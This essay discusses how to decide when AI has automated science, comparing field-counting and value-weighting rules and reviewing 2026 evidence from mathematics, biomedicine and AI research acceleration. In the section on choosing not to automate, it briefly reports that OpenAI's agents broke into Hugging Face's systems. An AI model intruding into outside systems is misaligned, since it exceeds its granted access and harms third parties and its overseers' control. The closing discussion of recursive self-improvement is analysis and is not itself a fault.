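| 6 broad fields | 6 | 2 | Not reached |
| 2002 list | 20 | 10 | Not reached |
| 2002 list, with mathematics and computer sciences split | 21 | 11 | Reached |
| Current list | 42 | 18 | Not reached |

On the current list, the same AI again passes in fewer than half of the fields. The revision also increased the number of engineering classes from 3 to 11, and in this example the AI passes in only one of them.

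The effect can be as large as one likes. Splitting a field that AI has passed into m parts adds m − 1 to the number of passes and m − 1 to the length of the list. If AI has passed in p of n fields, its share becomes

(p + m − 1) ÷ (n + m − 1)

which gets closer to 100% as m grows. An AI that had passed in only 5 of the 42 sub-fields, including mathematics, would have a majority if someone divided mathematics into 34 specialties, since it would then have passed in 38 of 75. Splitting fields that AI has failed pushes the share down towards zero in the same way.

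A related complaint is that every field counts equally. On the OECD's list, mathematics is one sub-field, and so is clinical medicine, which covers more than two dozen specialties from cardiology to psychiatry. Biotechnology counts as four sub-fields because the experts whom the OECD consulted recommended dividing it among engineering, medicine and agriculture. Environmental biotechnology therefore counts for as much as all of clinical medicine. Weighting fields by the value of their research would deal with this, but it would require estimating that value.

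Each of the 6 broad fields has a sub-field for whatever is left over, and 3 of these, such as "other natural sciences", have no listed contents, so it is unclear what AI would have to do to pass in them. The social sciences and humanities account for 14 of the 42 sub-fields. Karnofsky was interested in scientific and technological advancement, and presumably would not have wanted literary theory to help decide whether that advancement was automatic. Without those 14, a majority would be 15 of 28, and the AI in the example would have passed in 4.

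### Fixing the list in advance

Forecasters can choose a list of fields before anyone knows the results and then keep to it. That stops people from redrawing boundaries to get the verdict they want, and it makes it possible to settle a bet. But it does not explain why anyone else should care about the verdict. Two forecasters with different lists could each follow their own rule and announce the automation of science ten years apart.

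Using an official list helps somewhat more, because its compilers had no stake in the question. But the OECD's statisticians drew theirs up to sort spending and staff, and their reasons for dividing fields as they did have little to do with automation. They kept the number of sub-fields low partly to save national statistical offices work, and they stayed close to the old list to keep figures comparable across years. The OECD calls the result a compromise between different viewpoints and users' needs.

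The OECD's *Classification and distribution by Fields of Research and Development (FORD)* groups research projects by the knowledge they draw on, the things they study, their methods, and the uses they serve. Medicine and agriculture are separate because of their uses. For automation, methods matter most, particularly how researchers test their ideas. The OECD's "physical sciences" include both theoretical work on particles, which needs a desk and a computer, and astronomy, which needs telescopes. AI might take over much of the theory long before it could build and run an observatory, and counting the physical sciences as one field, either automated or not, would not show that difference.

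The OECD expects to keep revising the sub-fields as new areas emerge, so a forecaster has to specify which edition they are using. Measuring AI's contribution by counting papers is also difficult because journals do not fit neatly into the sub-fields. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science database of publications, warns in its *OECD Category Schema* that its journal categories overlap, so the figure for a broad field may not equal the sum of its parts.

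A more convincing repair is to apply the rule to several reasonable lists and accept the verdict only if they agree. On three of the four lists in the table, AI has not automated science, and on the fourth it has by a margin of one field, so the cautious answer would be "not yet". The drawback is that the lists would disagree for some time, possibly years, and there would be no verdict in that period. That seems acceptable, since there would be no fact then about whether AI had automated science.

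### Where fields stood in late 2026

#### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest candidate for a field that AI has transformed. In May 2026, Axios reported in *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* that a system from the company Axiom had in some cases produced a complete, machine-verified proof of an open research problem in about 24 hours without human help. OpenAI then published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of its Astra model. Finding all ten would have cost roughly $2,000 in computation at the prices of an existing OpenAI model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

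On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a reliable success rate, because OpenAI chose what to publish and some of the results are partial. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called on the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

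About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs not checked in Lean to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspects people will find more errors.

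Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but the count comes from the company's own early checks and is only a lower limit on the number of errors. Experts may be slow to find the rest because some of the papers are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. If he had received it as a journal editor, he said, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

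A Lean proof removes most doubts about whether a theorem is true, but the written paper may not match the proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

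In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified it a day later, after running it through several independent checkers. By Alpöge's account, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

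Whether mathematics had reached parity by then depends on what one takes the field to produce. If it produces true theorems, losing the AI would now arguably be a greater loss than losing the mathematicians, and mathematics seems clearly to have reached adequacy. Without AI, mathematicians would return to about their pace at the start of 2026, whereas the models could go on proving theorems and checking them in Lean without mathematicians, although nobody would pick the promising approach as Alpöge did. But if mathematics produces theorems that people understand and can build on, removing the mathematicians removes nearly all of the output, and the field is not close to parity. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, seemed to be making a similar point when he told a meeting of mathematicians in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

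#### Biology and medicine

Biomedical research looks very different. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues divided a research project into nine tasks, from reviewing the literature to publication. Eight are mainly cognitive, and one, carrying out the experiments, is physical. They described three levels of AI: none, partial automation under close human direction, and expert-level work with little or no supervision. They also searched the literature for measured speed-ups and interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers.

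They concluded that the AI of the time could make research about twice as fast, and that future AI might speed up physical tasks by as much as 25 times and cognitive tasks by as much as 100 times. The evidence behind these figures is uneven. One of the largest speed-ups, 75 to 300 times, comes from comparing a system that wrote an encyclopaedia-style article in 8 minutes with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors said they needed for such an article. A laboratory robotic system made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, or 1.7 times as fast. The eight researchers doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments, but thought it plausible that it would do so for writing and reviewing papers. All eight expected the scientific community's slow adoption of new tools to be a critical bottleneck.

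Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that steps that nobody can speed up may severely limit these gains. As a rough illustration, suppose that a project divides its time equally between desk and bench, and that AI achieves the full speedups of 100 times at the desk and 25 times at the bench. The project would finish 40 times as fast. If a tenth of the original time went on waiting for cells to grow or animals to age, and the rest were divided equally as before, it would finish only about 8 times as fast.

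The study deliberately left out changes in method, such as replacing experiments with simulations, so its figures could be too low. The figures also measure acceleration, not automation. Even at the highest level of AI in the study, people give final approval for ethics applications and publication.

There is also an older randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory. Of those who had help from mid-2025 AI models, 5.2% completed the work, against 6.6% of those who did not. So few people succeeded in either group that the difference could easily be chance, so the AI had no detectable effect. However, the trial tested whether AI could help beginners, while a parity bar is about what would happen to a field that lost its experts. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, so part of the gap between mathematics and biology may come from comparing the newest systems in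 one field with much older systems in the other.

Still, there are good reasons to expect much of the gap to last. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that as ideas become almost free, the cost of testing them will determine the pace of progress, and that this cost varies enormously between fields. Computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but someone has to make and examine each one to confirm it. The cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, after inflation, despite better computational design. They write that progress may therefore be "highly jagged", with fields that can check results by computer moving ahead of the others. The paper argues for this outcome but does not measure it, and testing costs can change. Sequencing a human genome, for example,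 has become cheaper by several orders of magnitude.

#### A tally

Nobody appears to have published a 2026 survey or index that holds every field to the same bar, so any count depends heavily on judgement. Under a parity bar and the OECD's current list, a generous judge at the end of 2026 might pass mathematics, and might also pass computer and information sciences, where much of the evidence is AI companies' measurements of their own research. That would be 2 passes out of 42, and a majority requires 22. On the 2002 list, mathematics and computer sciences share a class, so a judge who was sure of mathematics but doubtful about computing would record no passes. Law, history and economics need few laboratories, but they have no equivalent of Lean, so it would be hard to show that AI had passed in them even if it had.

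A forecaster who adopts the majority rule to avoid waiting for robots would probably still have to wait for AI to run many laboratories, though perhaps not clinical trials. If AI reached parity in mathematics, computing, and all the social sciences and humanities, including archaeology, which needs people or robots to dig, it would have passed in 16 of the 42 sub-fields. The other 6 needed for a majority would have to come from the remaining natural sciences, engineering, medicine and agriculture.

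## Weighting fields by the economic value of their research

The value-weighted rule counts each field by the economic value of its research, so clinical medicine can matter far more than environmental biotechnology. As a formula, the rule requires that

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ ≥ T

where wᵢ is field i's share of the total value of research, aᵢ is the share of that field which AI has automated, and T is the threshold. The weights add up to 1.

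A judge can set aᵢ to 1 for a field that passes and 0 for one that doesn't, or allow values in between. If AI did 60% of the work in every field, fractional scores would give 0.6 and meet a threshold of one half, even though every field would stop if its people left. All-or-nothing scores would give 0. They suit a milestone better, while fractional scores are more useful for tracking progress from year to year.

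If each field counts as either automated or not, the other three rules are special cases of this one. Equal weights and a threshold just above one half give the majority rule, and a threshold of 1 gives the every-field rule. Putting all the weight on AI research gives the usual single-field rule.

Weights also remove the majority rule's main weakness, because splitting a field into more pieces splits its weight too. If mathematics accounts for 1% of the value of research, its 34 specialties together account for 1%. The difficulty is deciding what the weights should be.

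### Four kinds of weight

Research spending is the easiest weight to find, since governments publish it. Researchers' wages are a narrower measure that leaves out chemicals, buildings and equipment and counts only the work that AI would take over. Weighting by social return means multiplying a field's spending by the benefit per dollar to everyone, including competitors who copy an invention and patients who use a drug after its patent expires. Economists can try to measure one part of the social return, a field's contribution to productivity growth, but this misses benefits that don't appear in output, such as extra years of life after retirement.

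According to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, basic research made up 15% of that total, applied research 19%, and development, which turns knowledge into new or better products, 67%. Companies performed $722 billion of the total, or 77%, but NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* classes $568 billion of that as development. If development doesn't count as science, two-thirds of the total is excluded, and companies' share of the rest falls to about half.

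Universities also divide their research spending very differently from companies. Of the $117.6 billion that universities spent in the 2024 fiscal year, NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population* assigns 57% to the life sciences, 16% to engineering, 3% to computer and information sciences, and 1% to mathematics and statistics. Under these weights, AI could not reach a threshold of one half without the life sciences, because all other fields make up only 43%. If a judge passed only mathematics and computer science at the end of 2026, the score would be about 4%.

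Weighting fields by companies' own R&D spending gives computing a far larger role. In 2023, companies spent $635 billion of their own money on R&D they performed in the United States. According to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*, 45% of this went to software, 18% to biotechnology and 10% to AI. These categories overlap, and the software and AI figures rest mostly on statistical adjustments for companies that didn't answer the survey. Still, AI that automated only software R&D would come close to a threshold of one half without doing any laboratory work.

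The ranking changes again if we count people instead of dollars. The table below uses NCSES's *Worldwide, domestic, and foreign R&D paid for by the company and others*, which covers all the R&D that companies performed in the United States in 2023.

| Industry | Share of business R&D spending | Share of business R&D staff |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 17.5% | 8.7% |
| Data processing and hosting | 7.4% | 8.7% |
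| Software publishing | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 6.9% | 5.3% |
| Aerospace | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| Motor vehicles | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Computer systems design | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Machinery | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Machinery ranks last of the eight industries by R&D spending but fourth by R&D staff, while aerospace falls from fifth by spending to last by staff. Pharmaceutical companies spend about $683,000 per R&D employee, compared with $198,000 in machinery. Clinical trials are expensive, so weighting by spending gives the most weight to pharmaceuticals, where AI may be slow to help.

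Staff numbers only approximate wages, since pay differs. In NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*, manufacturers accounted for 54% of company-funded R&D in 2022 by total cost and 51% by salaries and benefits, but 47% when employee stock and the cost of temporary staff are added to salaries and benefits. An AI that automated all R&D in manufacturing and nothing else would therefore meet or miss a threshold of one half depending on whether those two costs counted as pay.

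No official source lists the social return on research in each field, but public and private R&D can be roughly compared. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett put public R&D at about a quarter of American R&D spending and estimated that public and private R&D each added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. By that measure, public research counts for half of the total instead of a quarter, and a public dollar has added three times as much to growth as a private one. The two estimates come from different methods, so the ratio could easily be far off.

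These figures describe industries, technologies or funding sources, so a forecaster who wants weights for organic chemistry or cell biology still has to guess how drug companies divide their budgets among fields.

Even with perfect figures, the rule would undervalue research on instruments, as the majority rule does. Makers of measuring, navigational, control and electromedical instruments perform about 2% of US business R&D, so AI could meet a 95% threshold without automating their research.

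### Weights that move

Spending shares change even without much help from AI. Between 2013 and 2023, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, cloud computing rose from 1.2% of business R&D to 7.1%, and biotechnology-based drugs from 2.2% to 7.9%. Semiconductors fell from 9.5% to 6.9%, even though the dollars companies spent on them rose 60%. Because NCSES only began listing cloud computing separately in 2013, some of its rise may come from companies getting used to the category.

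AI would change the weights much faster, and it could lower the weight of the fields where it cuts costs most. Suppose science has two fields, each taking half of all spending, and AI cuts the cost of research in one by a factor of 100. If the elasticity of substitution between the fields, σ, is 0.5, funders will buy 10 times as much of the cheaper research relative to the other kind (100 to the power of 0.5). At a hundredth of the price, that research will receive a tenth as much spending as the other field. Its share of spending will fall from 50% to 1/11, or about 9%, as the machines' share did in Benjamin Jones's model of a research project.

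In general, if a field starts with a share s and its costs fall by a factor of c, its new share is

s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × c^(1−σ))

With σ = 0.3, the cheap field in the example would keep only 3.8% of spending. With σ = 1 its share would stay at 50%, and with σ = 2 it would rise to 99%, because funders would move nearly all their money from the expensive field to the cheap one.

With σ = 0.5, AI has automated half of research by the old weights and about a tenth by the new ones. The old weights measure how much of the research that people used to pay for AI can now do, while the new weights measure how much of today's research money goes to fields that AI has automated. The new weights also indicate that further improvement would help most in the field that AI has not yet automated.

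Neither weight gives the overall gain for a fixed budget, which is 3.3 times, as in Benjamin Jones's model. A single fixed weight for the automated field would have to be about 26% to give that figure, since 100 to the power of 0.26 is 3.3. The 26% is an average of the weights the field had while its costs were falling.

If a forecaster updates the weights every year, science can count as automated and later stop counting. Suppose AI passes in a field with 60% of spending, which meets a threshold of one half. With σ = 0.5, the field's share drops below one half once better AI cuts its costs below 44% of their old level, and the milestone lapses.

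Current wages are even worse weights, because a field with no human researchers pays no wages and so has no weight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes the capital share of AI R&D spending as one measure of how far automation has gone. If that share rose, with more money going to machines and less to people, the wage weight of AI research would fall just as AI was taking over the field.

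For a milestone, weights fixed at a date before AI had much effect seem better. Fixed weights keep the verdict stable, but they go out of date, and fields that appear later have no weight. A forecaster using 2013 weights ten years later would have given cloud computing about a sixth of its actual share. One compromise is to fix the weights for ten years at a time and publish the score under both old and new weights when they change.

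### Average and marginal value

The average value of a field's research is its total benefit divided by its total cost, and the marginal value is the benefit of spending one more dollar on it. Research on smallpox has an enormous average value because it helped eradicate the disease, but another dollar spent on a better vaccine today would do very little, and automating that research would also do little.

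Spending shares are well justified as marginal weights if funders move money between fields until the last dollar does equal good in each. Making a field's research 1% cheaper is then worth 1% of what the field spends, so a field with a tenth of the spending gets a tenth of the weight. But companies move money according to their own profits, and much of the benefit of research goes to other people, so spending shares give too little weight to fields whose results are easy to copy.

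The justification also holds only for small changes in the amount of research. Full automation would be a large change, and its value depends on how quickly the benefits shrink as research becomes plentiful. With a hundred times as much research, battery chemistry might keep producing useful results for decades, while lorry aerodynamics might run out of useful things to find within a year. You could not tell this from current spending on the two fields.

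### Research or ordinary work

Weighting fields by AI companies' revenue would mostly measure the value AI creates outside research. A company that sells hospitals a model for reading X-rays, for example, earns revenue from medicine without automating any medical research.

Erdil and Barnett argue in an essay for Epoch AI that ordinary work will be a larger source of AI's value than R&D at every stage. They disagree with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who have all described faster science as a main benefit of AI. They accept that a technology that fully automated R&D and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they claim that people would get more value from using AI elsewhere.

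#### R&D has contributed little to past growth

US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points of this to private R&D, and Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for public R&D, so R&D accounts for about 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening (more equipment per worker). Erdil and Barnett credit much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

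Critics replied that past R&D depended on human researchers, who take decades to train and can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day. AI would remove those limits, so R&D's past share of growth may be a poor guide. Erdil and Barnett had partly anticipated this, writing that even if R&D drove all growth in total factor productivity, published estimates would imply that 1% more R&D spending raises output by about 0.3%, while 1% more labour raises it by 0.6%.

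#### Spending follows the same pattern

Americans invest about $5 trillion a year in capital and, by Erdil and Barnett's figures, $1 trillion in private R&D. This five-to-one ratio matches the contributions of capital and private R&D to growth, which were about 50% and 10%. But by NCSES's figures, companies funded only about three-quarters of the estimated $993 billion spent on R&D in 2024, or roughly $740 billion. That makes the ratio closer to seven to one, so a dollar of private R&D has apparently done somewhat more for growth than a dollar of capital investment.

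#### Labour is a much bigger target

Erdil and Barnett estimate that output responds about five times as strongly to labour as to R&D, and that employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. They conclude that automating labour broadly would raise output far more than automating R&D. That is plausible if all labour were automated.

But the same numbers imply that the first AI workers would add more in R&D. If R&D has a fifth of labour's effect on output with a twentieth of the workers, an extra worker there adds about four times as much as one elsewhere. The true advantage is smaller, because some of R&D's effect comes from equipment and its benefits take longer to arrive. Companies might still use their AIs for ordinary work because, as the essay points out, most of the gains from R&D go to others.

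#### AI research is no exception

The same limits may apply to AI that improves its own software. Erdil and Barnett earlier judged a self-sustaining acceleration about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. They now think experiments matter too, because AI has had both the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, each multiplying by around 3 to 4 a year. If effort and computing power were as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital in US manufacturing, where one estimate of σ is 0.7, the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient. They admit that the evidence is low quality and that σ could be 1 or more in AI research.

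They also argue that software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools had already automated parts of research without an explosion of progress. Critics replied that the coding tools had only just become good. By 2026, as Chan and colleagues note, AI was generating half of the new code at Google, so the years after the essay will be a better test than the years before it. Critics also replied that the essay leaves out research on chips, which could form its own feedback loop alongside software.

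#### Research is too varied to automate early

O*NET, a survey of American occupations, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett judged that 6 of them require only abstract reasoning, including only 1 of the 5 most important. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work needs physical presence or complex use of computers. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already have automated a large share of other jobs.

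The labels are guesses, but the argument is strong for laboratory fields, and biomedical research in 2026 fits it well. It is much weaker for mathematics, which needs little except abstract reasoning. Critics also argued that AI research might be automated early because its researchers are very expensive, failed attempts cost little, few regulations apply, and AI companies know the work and have records of it to train on.

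#### What kind of value?

Some critics objected to the word "value", arguing that if AI cured cancer, the benefit to humanity would probably be much greater than the rise in output. Barnett replied that the essay was not ranking technological progress below other goods, since progress also depends on infrastructure and on people who put inventions to use. The essay's thesis was that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating labour broadly. Others argued that governments would care more about national power and would want AI applied first to chip design, cyber operations and weapons research.

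Erdil and Barnett's argument means that AI could meet a value-weighted milestone for science before or after most of its economic effect has occurred. Someone who mainly wants to forecast output should weight jobs by their wages instead of weighting fields. The argument doesn't help with deciding how to weigh chemistry against geology.

### Basic research

Number theory, the study of whole numbers, had almost no commercial use for most of its history, so someone weighting fields by economic value in 1950 would have given it very little weight. Since the late 1970s, methods built on it have protected bank payments and private messages.

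Spending weights have the same fault today, partly because mathematicians need little equipment. Companies put only 6% of their R&D money into basic research and perform less than a third of the nation's basic research, so weights taken from business spending would nearly ignore it. An AI that automated basic research and left development to people would score low under any of the spending weights, even though it might eventually change more than an AI that did the reverse.

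Weighting fields by social returns would be fairer to basic research, but a judge in 2035 can't know what its discoveries will be worth in 2075. The weights would also depend heavily on the discount rate, which converts future benefits into present value. A benefit of $1 billion in 40 years is worth about $450 million today at 2% a year and about $140 million at 5%. Two judges who agreed on every fact but used these different rates could therefore disagree about a field's weight by a factor of about three.

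One could give all basic research the average return of past basic research. This avoids predicting which discoveries will pay off, but it treats number theory and cosmology as equally valuable per dollar. It also assumes that the delay between discovery and application will stay the same. If AI worked out the applications of a discovery in two years instead of forty, basic research would deserve much more weight than its past returns suggest.

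### AI research

Weighted by company spending in 2023, AI research counts for about a tenth of the total, and AI spending has grown since then. Even an up-to-date share would miss AI's effect on other fields. Better AI can speed up chemistry, medicine and engineering, but the savings appear in those fields' budgets.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose AI research receives 10% of research spending, and making it 10% more productive makes every other field 2% more productive. The direct gain is 10% of 10%, or 1%, and the gain in the other fields is 2% of 90%, or 1.8%. Weighting by spending counts only the direct gain, which is little more than a third of the total.

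One could add these spillovers to the weight of AI research, and do the same for instruments and mathematics. Growth models can supply such weights for software, hardware and general research, but the results depend on how strongly each field helps the others, which is hard to measure in advance. The spillovers from AI research also depend on how good AI already is. AI research has no spillovers in chemistry if its models can't help chemists, however much developers spend.

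## Requiring only AI research

Under the single-field rule, AI has automated science once a field that the forecaster names beforehand meets the bar. Nearly everyone who uses the rule names AI research, although it received only about a tenth of companies' research spending in 2023. They choose it because they expect automated AI research to lead to automation in other fields, such as chemistry.

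Their argument has four steps:

1. AI can take over AI research before it takes over most other fields.
2. Automated AI research will speed up progress in AI.
3. The better systems that result will be able to automate the remaining fields.
4. The automation of AI research is therefore the turning point, and a milestone should mark it.

The evidence is strongest for the claim about timing, weaker for the claim about speed, and weakest for the claim that other fields will follow.

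### What AI research consists of

Under this rule, a judge doesn't have to list every branch of science or estimate what each is worth, but the same difficulties arise within AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. An AI could be excellent at the engineering and poor at the research.

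Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work much more finely. The O\*NET survey of American jobs has an entry for computer and information research scientists, but its tasks are so broad that they cover nearly anything an AI engineer does. Epoch's researchers listed more than sixty narrower tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. They rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they thought AI had automated it. At level 2, AI assists while a person does most of the work. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it leads and a person supervises, and at level 5 it works with little or no human involvement.

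Epoch split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. That makes sense for tracking progress, but the length of the list then depends on a forecast, so "half of the tasks" is as ambiguous as "half of the fields". Epoch also points out that some tasks may disappear, since AIs might inform one another without writing memos. If future AI makes progress in ways that look nothing like human research, the list would miss it.

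### Whether AI research comes early

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI may well automate AI R&D before most other work, because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success, and would give a company that automated it a large advantage over its competitors. The authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and also Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI R&D.

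The claim that AI research will be automated before every other field may already be false, because mathematics was probably closer to automation at the end of 2026. The argument can still hold, but only if AI research is automated before most fields and automating it makes AI better at other things, whereas proving the Riemann hypothesis, for example, doesn't make Claude better at chemistry.

#### The companies' figures

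In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that applies Epoch's scale to its own research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, Claude collaborated (level 3) or led (level 4). It did not reach level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

That is a very fast rise, but Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to do the rating. The models may rate work like their own too highly. The records probably also cover written work better than decisions made in conversation.

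Even at face value, the index is a poor guide to whether the field has passed. People correct and approve Claude's work on the tasks it leads, and they do much more than that on the other 74%. The share at level 4 could reach 100% in a field that would still stop without its people. A share of 26% also doesn't imply a large gain in speed. If research were a series of steps, and Claude did its 26% instantly while nothing else got faster, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks on which people and Claude collaborate.

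In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computation a day at the company's public prices.

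The agents already work more hours than the people, but an hour of an agent's work is worth less than an hour of a person's. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch's task groups. In January the output was mainly code for research and infrastructure. By August every kind of work had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of the output. People set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to build on them.

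A small part of AI research, such as planning, could be the most important. If planning makes up 2% of the work by volume but half by value, an index that counts volume could approach 100% even if AI did little of the planning. A forecaster who considers only AI research to avoid weighting fields therefore still has to decide how to weight tasks.

Chan, Winter and colleagues mention an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review. This result is easy to overrate because the paper was reviewed for a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than in the main programme. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

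#### Whether the pace has changed

The most useful outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

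This estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the change. It very tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

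If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone speeds up research by about 1.7 times if the causes multiply, or 1.8 times if they add. Anthropic's own view is not far from this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August Risk Report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe it was twice as fast. By the autumn of 2026, a doubling due to AI alone was therefore within METR's range, but nobody had established one.

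There are reasons to treat even the lower figure with care. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. The 1.4 is arguably more relevant here, because the rule is about a field and Anthropic is one company. METR also thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better. METR's index favours tasks that are easy to check. As Chan and colleagues pointed out in their earlier paper on measuring automation, benchmarks mainly test software engineering, not the choice of research ideas.

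Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify and wrote that many of its conclusions match his own. Cotra, whose colleagues at METR did the study, thought Anthropic had apparently crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

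A speed-up of any size is not the same as automation. If AI makes Anthropic 1.75 times as fast, losing the AI would cut its pace by a little over 40%. Losing the staff would almost certainly cut it far more, because METR heard at Anthropic that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions. By Cotra's definition, then, AI research has not reached parity, and it has probably not reached adequacy either, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a bigger role.

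#### A field that people choose not to automate

The case that AI research will be automated early assumes that companies will automate it as soon as they can, which had become less certain by late 2026. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Indian Express.

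Suppose that by 2035 AI runs nearly all research in chemistry, medicine and physics, but the law requires people to direct every project that makes AI more capable. If a field counts as automated only when AI actually does the work, science is not automated under the single-field rule. The every-field rule would give the same odd result, while the majority and value-weighted rules would not. If AI only has to be able to do the work, the milestone arrives much earlier, but somebody would have to judge an ability that the law kept every company from using.

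### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain how automating AI research could speed up AI progress. Today, people do the research that improves AI software, which includes the structure of models, training methods, data, and the tools and programs around a model. If AI could replace every remote researcher at the leading companies, better software would mean better researchers, or more of them for the same money, and they would improve the software further. This loop needs no new chips, so it could run much faster than one that had to wait for factories.

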